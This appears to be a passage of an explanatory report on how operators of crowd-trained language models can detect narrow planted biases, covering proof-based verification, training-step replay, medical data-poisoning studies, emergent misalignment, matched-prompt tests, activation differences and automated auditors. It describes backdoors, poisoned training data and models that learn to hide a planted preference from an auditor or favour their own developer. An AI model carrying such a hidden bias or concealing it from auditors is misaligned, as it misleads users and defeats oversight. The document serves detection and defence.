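Liang and colleagues estimate that, for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, creating a proof takes 41 to 59 seconds on one data-centre graphics processor and checking it takes under half a second. Creating a proof for the largest configuration, with 13 billion parameters, takes 131 seconds. Committing to the weights takes roughly another two minutes per billion parameters, once for each version. An older system that proves each training step needed 882 seconds per step for an image model with only 10 million parameters. Liang and colleagues prove only the evaluation, so the proving time doesn't depend on the length of the training run.

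These figures cover a single text of 512 tokens. If proving time grows in proportion to the number of texts, proving a test of 2,000 such texts would take 23 to 33 hours for the smaller models and about three days for the largest. Committing to a model the size of Covenant-72B would take two and a half to three hours at the same rate.

The estimates are also indirect. Liang and colleagues timed the separate operations on artificial numbers with the dimensions of real models, filled some gaps by interpolation and added up the results, rather than timing a complete proof for a real model. The proof also applies to a copy of the model with rounded weights, and even small changes in precision can alter some answers.

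They warn that a certificate is evidence about one stated property, not a general guarantee of safety. A proof of the average loss would be just as valid for a model with the glove bias as for one without it. The auditor could request a proof on texts about glove suppliers, but only if they had thought to check that subject. Users would need a separate proof that the service they use runs the committed model.

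#### Repeating training steps from records

Proof-of-Training-Steps, a method by Seddik and colleagues, checks the training instead of the result. For each step, the trainer records the starting model, the batch of data, the settings and the random seeds. The auditor repeats the step from this record and compares the new weights with the trainer's. The auditor rejects the step if the distance between them exceeds a threshold based on the ordinary variation between repeated honest runs.

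To save time, the auditor updates only the last layer or last few layers. The last layer's update depends on the whole batch and on the output of all the earlier layers, so a trainer who used different data would normally get different weights in that layer. One check takes about a third as long as the training step, and the auditor can include more layers for greater confidence.

Seddik and colleagues tested the method on four models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, using two kinds of backdoor, one that causes refusals and one that makes the model obey harmful requests. They report that it reliably detects attacks that poison as little as 10 per cent of a batch. A bias towards one supplier might need fewer poisoned examples, and this result doesn't show how well the method would detect an attack that small.

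Using it in an open network would require far more record-keeping. A Covenant-72B participant takes 30 training steps before sending one heavily compressed update, so an auditor would need the model and data from steps that participants don't currently share. Different graphics processors can also give slightly different results for the same calculation, so a network as varied as Agora's might need a higher threshold, which could let more small dishonest changes go undetected.

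The method confirms that a trainer used the declared data but does not check what the data contain. If the declared batch includes a hundred pages that praise one glove supplier, an honest repetition of the step gives the same weights, so the step passes. If someone later suspected the bias, an auditor could search the recorded batches for the supplier's name and find the steps that introduced it.

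## Tests aimed at narrow bias, 2025 to 2026

A language model can do well on general tests and still give dangerous advice on a few subjects. Alber, Yang and colleagues measured this in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (*Nature Medicine*, 2025). They simulated an attack on the Pile, a popular collection of training text, by planting false medical statements that an AI model had written.

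Corrupting 0.001 per cent of the training data significantly raised the risk of medical harm, according to NYU Langone, where the research team works. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* puts the amount at one million of 100 billion tokens and the increase in harmful content at 4.8 per cent. The corrupted models' scores on common medical benchmarks did not reveal the change. *Data Poisoning a Threat to Medical LLMs* names two of them, MedQA and PubMedQA. MedQA consists of exam questions and PubMedQA of questions about research abstracts, so neither measures how often a model repeats misinformation when asked for advice.

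*Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* had reported a similar result in 2024. The researchers planted false biomedical facts in a model by changing 1.1 per cent of its weights, and the model still performed as well as before on other biomedical tasks. They confirmed the effect on 1,025 false facts.

Alber and colleagues proposed screening the model's answers as it gives them, by comparing each one with a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships such as which drug treats which disease. In a simulation, the screen caught 91.9 per cent of the harmful content. It works without anyone knowing which subject an attacker chose, as long as the database covers that subject. NYU Langone doesn't report how often the screen flagged correct answers, which matters a great deal for a service with millions of users. The screen also works only when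 a question has a right answer, so it could not detect a bias towards one of several good glove suppliers.

*Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* concludes from the poisoning research that benchmark scores cannot be the main evidence of safety. It recommends testing specifically for planted misinformation, among other checks.

### When narrow training has wide effects

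Narrow training sometimes changes a model so broadly that a general gate might detect the change. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which researchers fine-tuned a model to write insecure code. Afterwards the model also praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Models changed this way scored 47.4 per cent on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods. This was lower than before the training, so a gate that included TruthfulQA could have stopped them.

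Dubiński and colleagues then mixed harmful examples with harmless ones. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20 per cent of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no harmful answers to general questions, and its TruthfulQA score matched the original model's. But 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, and 4.3 per cent were misaligned when a user asked about making quick money in the maritime industry.

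Mixing insecure code with ordinary conversations gave a similar result. Fewer than 0.4 per cent of GPT-4o's answers to the standard questions were misaligned, even when insecure code made up 90 per cent of the mixture. But when the instructions asked for answers in a programming format, the rate was 22.3 per cent with only 20 per cent insecure code. Further training on 10,000 harmless conversations did not remove this misalignment either.

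A crowd update probably resembles these diluted cases, because averaging combines one party's changes with those of many honest contributors. Dubiński and colleagues mixed examples in one model's training data rather than averaging separately trained updates, so the rates for crowd updates may differ. But an operator can't assume that a narrow attack will also cause damage elsewhere.

Even without dilution, the damage is broad but varies between evaluation questions, according to *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), so a gate with only a few questions about behaviour could miss it. A preference for one glove supplier is also much milder than deliberately insecure code, so there is less reason to expect it to affect other answers at all.

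### Four ways to look for a narrow bias

An operator therefore needs tests designed for the purpose. The main approaches differ in what the operator has to know in advance:

| Test | What the operator does | What the operator must know |
|---|---|---|
| Matched prompts | Changes one detail of a question and compares the answers | The subject and the detail that might matter |
| Old and new answers | Puts the same open-ended questions to both versions | The subject and what to count in the answers |
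| Activation differences | Compares the two models' internal calculations on ordinary text | No subject, but both sets of weights |
| Automated auditor | Has another AI model question the candidate | The kind of fault, but not the subject |

#### Matched prompts

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the use of matched prompts. They studied hiring, loan and university admission decisions by seven language models. For each task:

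1. A language model reads 30 of the applications and suggests attributes that might influence a decision.
2. Another model writes two versions of each application that differ only in one attribute. It might change "Neil" to "Neila", for example.
3. The model under test decides on both versions.
4. The program counts the cases where the decision changed, and discards attributes that the model openly gives as a reason.

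If an attribute has no effect, random variation should change about as many decisions in one direction as in the other. McNemar's test measures how far the counts depart from this:

z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

Here b is the number of applicants accepted only with the attribute, and c is the number accepted only without it. If b is 100 and c is 60, z is 40 / √160, or about 3.2. Chance alone would produce a difference this large in about one comparison in 600. That is convincing if the operator tested one attribute. If they tested 100, this result would fail, because keeping the total chance of a false alarm below 5 per cent requires a limit of 0.05 / 100, or one in 2,000, for each attribute.

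Arcuschin and colleagues found 52 significant biases that the models did not mention in their reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often for applicants from minority religions when the financial details were the same. When the researchers repeated one loan test five times, they found a gender bias every time and a preference for good English four times.

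They also planted biases by telling a model to secretly favour or penalise an attribute. The method found 34 of 40 of these and got the direction right each time. It missed the other six because it wrongly classed the model's reason as openly stated. A release gate would not need to check for openness, because favouring a supplier is a problem whether or not the assistant discloses it. But an instruction to discriminate may have a stronger effect than a small change in weights, so the method could still catch a smaller share of biases in crowd updates.

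To test an update, the operator would run each pair of prompts on both the current model and the candidate. For example, a pair might describe the same offer of gloves under two supplier names. If the better-known name raises acceptance by 2 points in the current model and by 30 in the candidate, the update has added 28 points of favouritism. The operator must first identify supplier names as an attribute to test, or use a language model to do so.

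#### Old and new answers to open-ended questions

Most requests to an assistant call for more than a yes or no. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) measured bias in longer answers by asking the same question many times with one detail changed. In one test, a user considering investing in an AI company asks how likely the AI bubble is to burst. Claude models gave lower probabilities when the user named Anthropic, their developer, than when the user named another company. GPT models showed no such difference, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was slightly biased against Google.

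Each probability is reasonable by itself, so the bias appears only when somebody compares the distributions. In another test, the models estimated quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user told them that an estimate on one side of a threshold would lead to a donation to a good cause. An unbiased model would land on that side half the time. GPT-5.6 did so in about 58 per cent of cases, and Claude Opus 4.8 in about 90 per cent.

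A bias can also affect parts of an answer that an operator hasn't thought to count. Betley and colleagues had users ask for research papers to help them decide whether to leave an interesting job for a better-paid one. Claude models described the research as more supportive of leaving when the offer came from Anthropic than when the user already worked there. Counting recommendations for each company would have missed this. An assistant could similarly name all four glove suppliers equally often but mention the drawbacks of only three.

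These experiments compared prompts within one model, but the same measurements work for comparing versions of a model. The operator gives both versions the same questions and looks for changes in the answers. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) introduces EMERGE, a benchmark of this kind for emergent misalignment. It tests a model on 3,202 items before and after fine-tuning and reports eight kinds of bad behaviour separately, because a single rate would not show which ones changed.

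EMERGE also uses matched harmless training as a control to separate the effect of bad examples from changes that any fine-tuning might cause. An operator could use earlier releases as a similar control. If honest updates typically move a supplier's share of recommendations by three points, a four-point change is weak evidence of tampering, even if it is statistically significant.

#### Differences inside the models

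An operator who holds the weights can compare how the two models process text, as well as what they write. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) describes a way to do this without knowing the subject of the training. The researchers ran the old and new models on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text and recorded the activations in the middle layer for the first five tokens. For each position, they calculated:

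average difference = mean of (activation in the new model − activation in the old model)

This gives a list of numbers for each position, which they made readable in two ways. They used existing techniques to find the words most closely associated with the difference. They also added a multiple of the difference to the new model's activations as it wrote, which exaggerates whatever the training changed. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, a model trained on risky financial advice began to promote high-growth stocks.

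The study covered 33 narrowly trained models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. An AI agent that had these results and could question the models was more than twice as good at identifying the general purpose of the training as an agent that could only question them. It was over 30 times better at identifying specific details.

But mixing unrelated text into the training data mostly removed the trace. The researchers suspect that the trace appears because the model overlearns a theme shared by all the training examples. They warn that models trained this narrowly may be poor substitutes for models trained in more usual ways. An aggregated update from a large crowd combines many themes, so the average difference could reflect the honest majority's work and show little of one contributor's. The method might work better if applied to each contributor's update separately, but secure aggregation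 prevents that.

### An auditor that chooses its own questions

An automated auditor is an AI model that sends prompts to another model, uses the answers to choose further prompts, and reports any faults it finds. Two examples are Petri (Fronsdal, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) and AuditBench Investigator (2026). These auditors can explore subjects that nobody listed in advance, but they may miss the one where the fault appears.

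Talaei, Chinta and colleagues (2026), in *Distill to Detect*, measured how often these auditors find a hidden preference and developed a way to make it easier to find. They trained one copy of Llama 3.2, a small language model with 3 billion parameters, to prefer owls and another to prefer Fanta, using text that never mentioned either. The Fanta model named the drink in half of its answers to 50 questions about soft drinks, but mentioned it no more often than the original model on unrelated subjects.

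Each auditor ran 30 sessions on each model. Petri normally looks for harmful behaviour, so Talaei and colleagues instructed it to look for an unusual preference instead. It sent short prompts such as "Name something you like", restarted the conversation after each answer and looked for anything that recurred. A session counted as a success only if the auditor named the planted preference. Petri succeeded in 37 per cent of sessions with the owl model and 33 per cent with the Fanta model.

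#### Amplifying the difference between versions

The biased model gives slightly different probabilities from the original even on prompts unrelated to owls or Fanta. These differences are usually too small to change the words it writes, so a normal conversation doesn't reveal them. Talaei and colleagues amplify them as follows:

1. They take the original model and keep its weights fixed.
2. They attach a cartridge, a small set of adjustable numbers that acts like a hidden introduction to every conversation. The best cartridge was the size of 16 tokens.
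3. They run 5,000 everyday instructions through the suspected model and train the cartridge until the original model, with the cartridge attached, gives similar probabilities for the next word.
4. They let the auditor question the original model with the cartridge attached.

The training reduces a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities, called the KL divergence:

difference = sum over all words of P · ln(P / Q)

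P is the probability the suspected model assigns to a word, and Q is the probability the original model assigns to it with its cartridge. Suppose P is 2 per cent and Q is 1 per cent for "Fanta", and the other words have the same relative proportions in both models. The difference is then 0.02 · ln(0.02 / 0.01) + 0.98 · ln(0.98 / 0.99), or about 0.004. It is zero if P and Q are equal for every word.

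A cartridge is too small to reproduce every change in a 3-billion-parameter model, so training concentrates on the strongest pattern that recurs across many prompts. In the owl model, the eight strongest components of the change in probabilities contained 86 per cent of the shift towards owl-related words but only 51 per cent of the overall change. The rest of the change consisted of many small effects, some of which hid the preference on unrelated prompts. The cartridge leaves out most of these effects, so the preference is easier to see.

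Larger add-ons also learned the preference and learned to hide it. When Talaei and colleagues trained a full copy of the model instead of a cartridge, it named Fanta in 74 per cent of its answers about soft drinks, but Petri detected the preference in only 47 per cent of sessions.

#### Success rates

| Planted preference and auditor | Suspected model | After amplification |
|---|---|---|
| Owls, Petri | 37% | 70% |
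| Owls, AuditBench Investigator | 13% | 30% |
| Fanta, Petri | 33% | 100% |
| Fanta, AuditBench Investigator | 17% | 67% |

With 30 sessions each, the improvements for Petri are too large to be plausibly due to chance. The rise from 13 to 30 per cent, however, is only from four sessions to nine and could be luck. The 30 sessions in each row of the table also all questioned the same model, so they provide little evidence of how results would vary between planted preferences.

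Further tests support the method, though less strongly on a different model. After Talaei and colleagues trained an owl-preferring model further on mathematics, Petri still identified the preference in 28 of 30 sessions with amplification. This is encouraging for crowd training, where later honest updates would similarly cover an earlier bias. On Qwen3, another small model, amplification raised Petri's success rate from 12 to 40 per cent for owls and from 8 to 47 per cent for Fanta, so most sessions still failed.

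The way the researchers planted the preferences may have favoured their method. They trained each model to behave as if it had a hidden instruction, and a cartridge works much like one. They acknowledge that poisoned data or direct changes to the weights might spread a bias over many weaker patterns, which a cartridge would capture less well. An operator could receive updates biased in these ways because it doesn't control how contributors produce them.

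#### False alarms

Petri and AuditBench Investigator also found things that nobody had planted. The most common was a bias towards nuclear energy, which came up in about 25 per cent of sessions. In about 60 per cent of those sessions, it was the auditor's only conclusion.

An operator who rejected a candidate whenever any session reported a bias would reject almost everything. If each session independently has a 25 per cent chance of a false finding, the chance of at least one in 30 sessions is over 99.9 per cent. Talaei and colleagues recommend counting how many sessions reach the same conclusion. But without amplification, Petri named Fanta in 33 per cent of sessions, not much more often than the auditors raised nuclear energy, so an operator who didn't already know the answer would have had trouble deciding which finding to believe.

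It would help to audit the current model the same way. If the auditor also reports a nuclear bias there, the new update probably didn't cause it. Amplification also needs a control, because a cartridge trained on an honest update will exaggerate that update's strongest change too. If contributors had mostly improved the assistant's chemistry, the auditor might report an unusual enthusiasm for chemistry. Talaei and colleagues do not report amplifying a fine-tuned model that had no planted preference, so the false-alarm rate of the whole procedure is unknown.

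The auditors' instructions may also encourage false findings. Petri was told that the model had a hidden preference, which was true in these tests but would be untrue of most daily candidates. Knowing the kind of fault in advance is an advantage, as it is for CHORUS, which looks only for refusals. Needing to know the kind of fault is less restrictive than needing to know its subject, but an auditor told to look for favourites might ignore wrong drug doses.

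A preference for a glove supplier would probably be harder to find than one for a soft drink, because a favourite drink is an obvious thing for an auditor to ask about, while few would ask where to buy laboratory gloves. Amplification might make the supplier's name appear in other answers, but nobody has tested this with a bias on such an obscure subject.

### The cost of testing 500 topics

If the operator can list the subjects in advance, testing them directly is affordable. Suppose the current model recommends a particular supplier in 50 per cent of its answers on some product, and the operator wants to notice a rise to 60 per cent. The formula used earlier for complaint rates gives the number of answers needed from each model:

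n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · (0.5 · 0.5 + 0.6 · 0.4) / (0.6 − 0.5)² ≈ 385

As with matched prompts, the operator divides the 5 per cent limit by the number of tests, which gives 0.0001 for each of 500 topics. The 1.96 in the formula then becomes 3.89, and n rises to about 1,100, for a total of 1.1 million answers across all topics and both models.

Arcuschin and colleagues paid about $3,512 for 2.29 million answers from seven models, or roughly 0.15 cents each. At that price, 1.1 million answers would cost about $1,700. Testing a release every week would cost under $90,000 a year, and less if the operator reuses the current model's answers from the previous test. Answers from large models cost more than this average, and writing good questions adds to the cost, but the operator can reuse the questions as long as contributors don't learn them.

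Scoring the answers takes little human work because nobody has to decide whether they are right. A program can count supplier names, while the accuracy tests described earlier needed people to label the test items. The answers should come from many different questions on each topic, because asking one question 1,100 times gives a precise result for that question but possibly little information about others.

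The cost rises quickly if the operator wants to detect smaller shifts or cover more subjects:

| Shift to detect | Topics | Answers per model on each topic | Answers in total | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 60% | 1 | 385 | 770 | $1 |
| 50% to 60% | 500 | 1,100 | 1.1 million | $1,700 |
| 50% to 60% | 10,000 | 1,430 | 29 million | $44,000 |
| 50% to 52% | 500 | 28,000 | 28 million | $43,000 |

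Each topic needs only slightly more answers when the list grows from 500 to 10,000 topics, so the total grows mainly because there are more topics to test. Detecting a very large shift takes far fewer answers.

The calculation assumes an 80 per cent chance of detecting each shift, so the test would miss one in five shifts of exactly ten points. Small shifts, like small losses of accuracy, can also add up over successive releases, so the operator should compare each candidate with a fixed earlier version as well as the current one.

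These figures apply only to topics on the list. If the list omits laboratory gloves, the test provides no evidence about them, just as OpenAI's release tests provided none about sycophancy.

Language models can suggest many more topics than a small team would. User requests are also a good source because they show what people ask about. Arcuschin and colleagues note that their method also cannot find a bias that nobody proposes, and they recommend adding suggestions from experts. A list drawn from all these sources would still miss some topics.

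An auditor costs much less to run. Thirty Petri sessions of up to 30 turns require at most 900 exchanges with the candidate, while the 500-topic test requires 550,000 answers. Using both makes sense because the auditor may find a preference on an unlisted subject, and the topic test has a known detection rate for listed ones. If the auditor reports a possible preference, the operator can add that subject to the list and measure the preference with the topic test.

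### Which shifts count as bias

A statistical correction reduces false alarms due to chance, but not flags on real changes that are harmless. Xu and Wu compared successive OpenAI models and found that ordinary updates change many answers. If an honest update truly moved 20 of the 500 topics by ten points, the test would flag about 16 of them, and someone would have to decide whether each change was acceptable.

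Some flagged changes will be improvements. If a manufacturer recalls a faulty batch of gloves, contributors' data may teach the model to stop recommending that supplier. That supplier's share of recommendations then falls from 25 per cent to zero, and the other three suppliers' shares rise to about 33 per cent each. A gate that automatically rejects large shifts would keep the old model, which still recommends the supplier. The same problem could arise with a medical model when doctors adopt a new treatment, and a knowledge-graph screen might also reject the new advice until somebody updated the database.

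Comparing a candidate with the current model also assumes that the current model is fair. Suppose an earlier update raised one supplier's share from 25 to 60 per cent and nobody noticed. When a later update brings the share back to 25, the gate detects a 35-point shift and blocks the correction. Comparing with the fixed earlier version would help if that version predated the bias, but it would also flag every legitimate change since then as a fault.

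The alternative is to compare the candidate with an outside standard, but people must first agree on one. If one of four equally good suppliers has 55 per cent of the market, an assistant that recommends it 40 per cent of the time favours it relative to an equal share of 25 per cent, but disfavours it relative to its market share. A contributor who works for a small supplier and one who works for the market leader could each sincerely call the other's preferred result biased. Asking more test questions would give a more precise estimate of the 40 per cent figure but would not settle which standard to use.

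Contributors might also disagree about the hiring and lending results. Every gender bias that Arcuschin and colleagues found favoured women, and every racial or ethnic bias favoured the minority-associated group. One contributor might see unfair treatment of equally qualified men, where another sees a reasonable response to discrimination elsewhere. Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" only to mean a systematic effect on decisions, and they let users of their method judge whether an effect is wrong for a particular task.

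For a crowd-trained model, that judgement usually falls to the operator, who may not be neutral if they sell one of the recommended products or depend on a large contributor. Letting contributors vote would reduce the operator's power, but in an open network one company could control many accounts. A federation of hospitals is in a better position because its members know one another and can appoint people to decide.

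In either case, it is safer for a flagged shift to trigger a review than an automatic rejection. A reviewer can compare the old and new answers and look for an explanation such as the glove recall. Even if secure aggregation hides whose update caused the shift, anyone can point to a public recall notice. The review delays a good correction by perhaps a day or two. If the correction contains urgent safety information, the operator can warn users separately in the meantime.

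The operator can also publish rules before any dispute arises. One rule might be that the assistant must not favour a supplier without a reason based on price, quality, safety or availability. Contributors could then object to the rule before anyone knows which supplier it will affect. The operator should still keep the test questions and the list of topics private, because contributors who saw the list would know which topics the tests don't cover.
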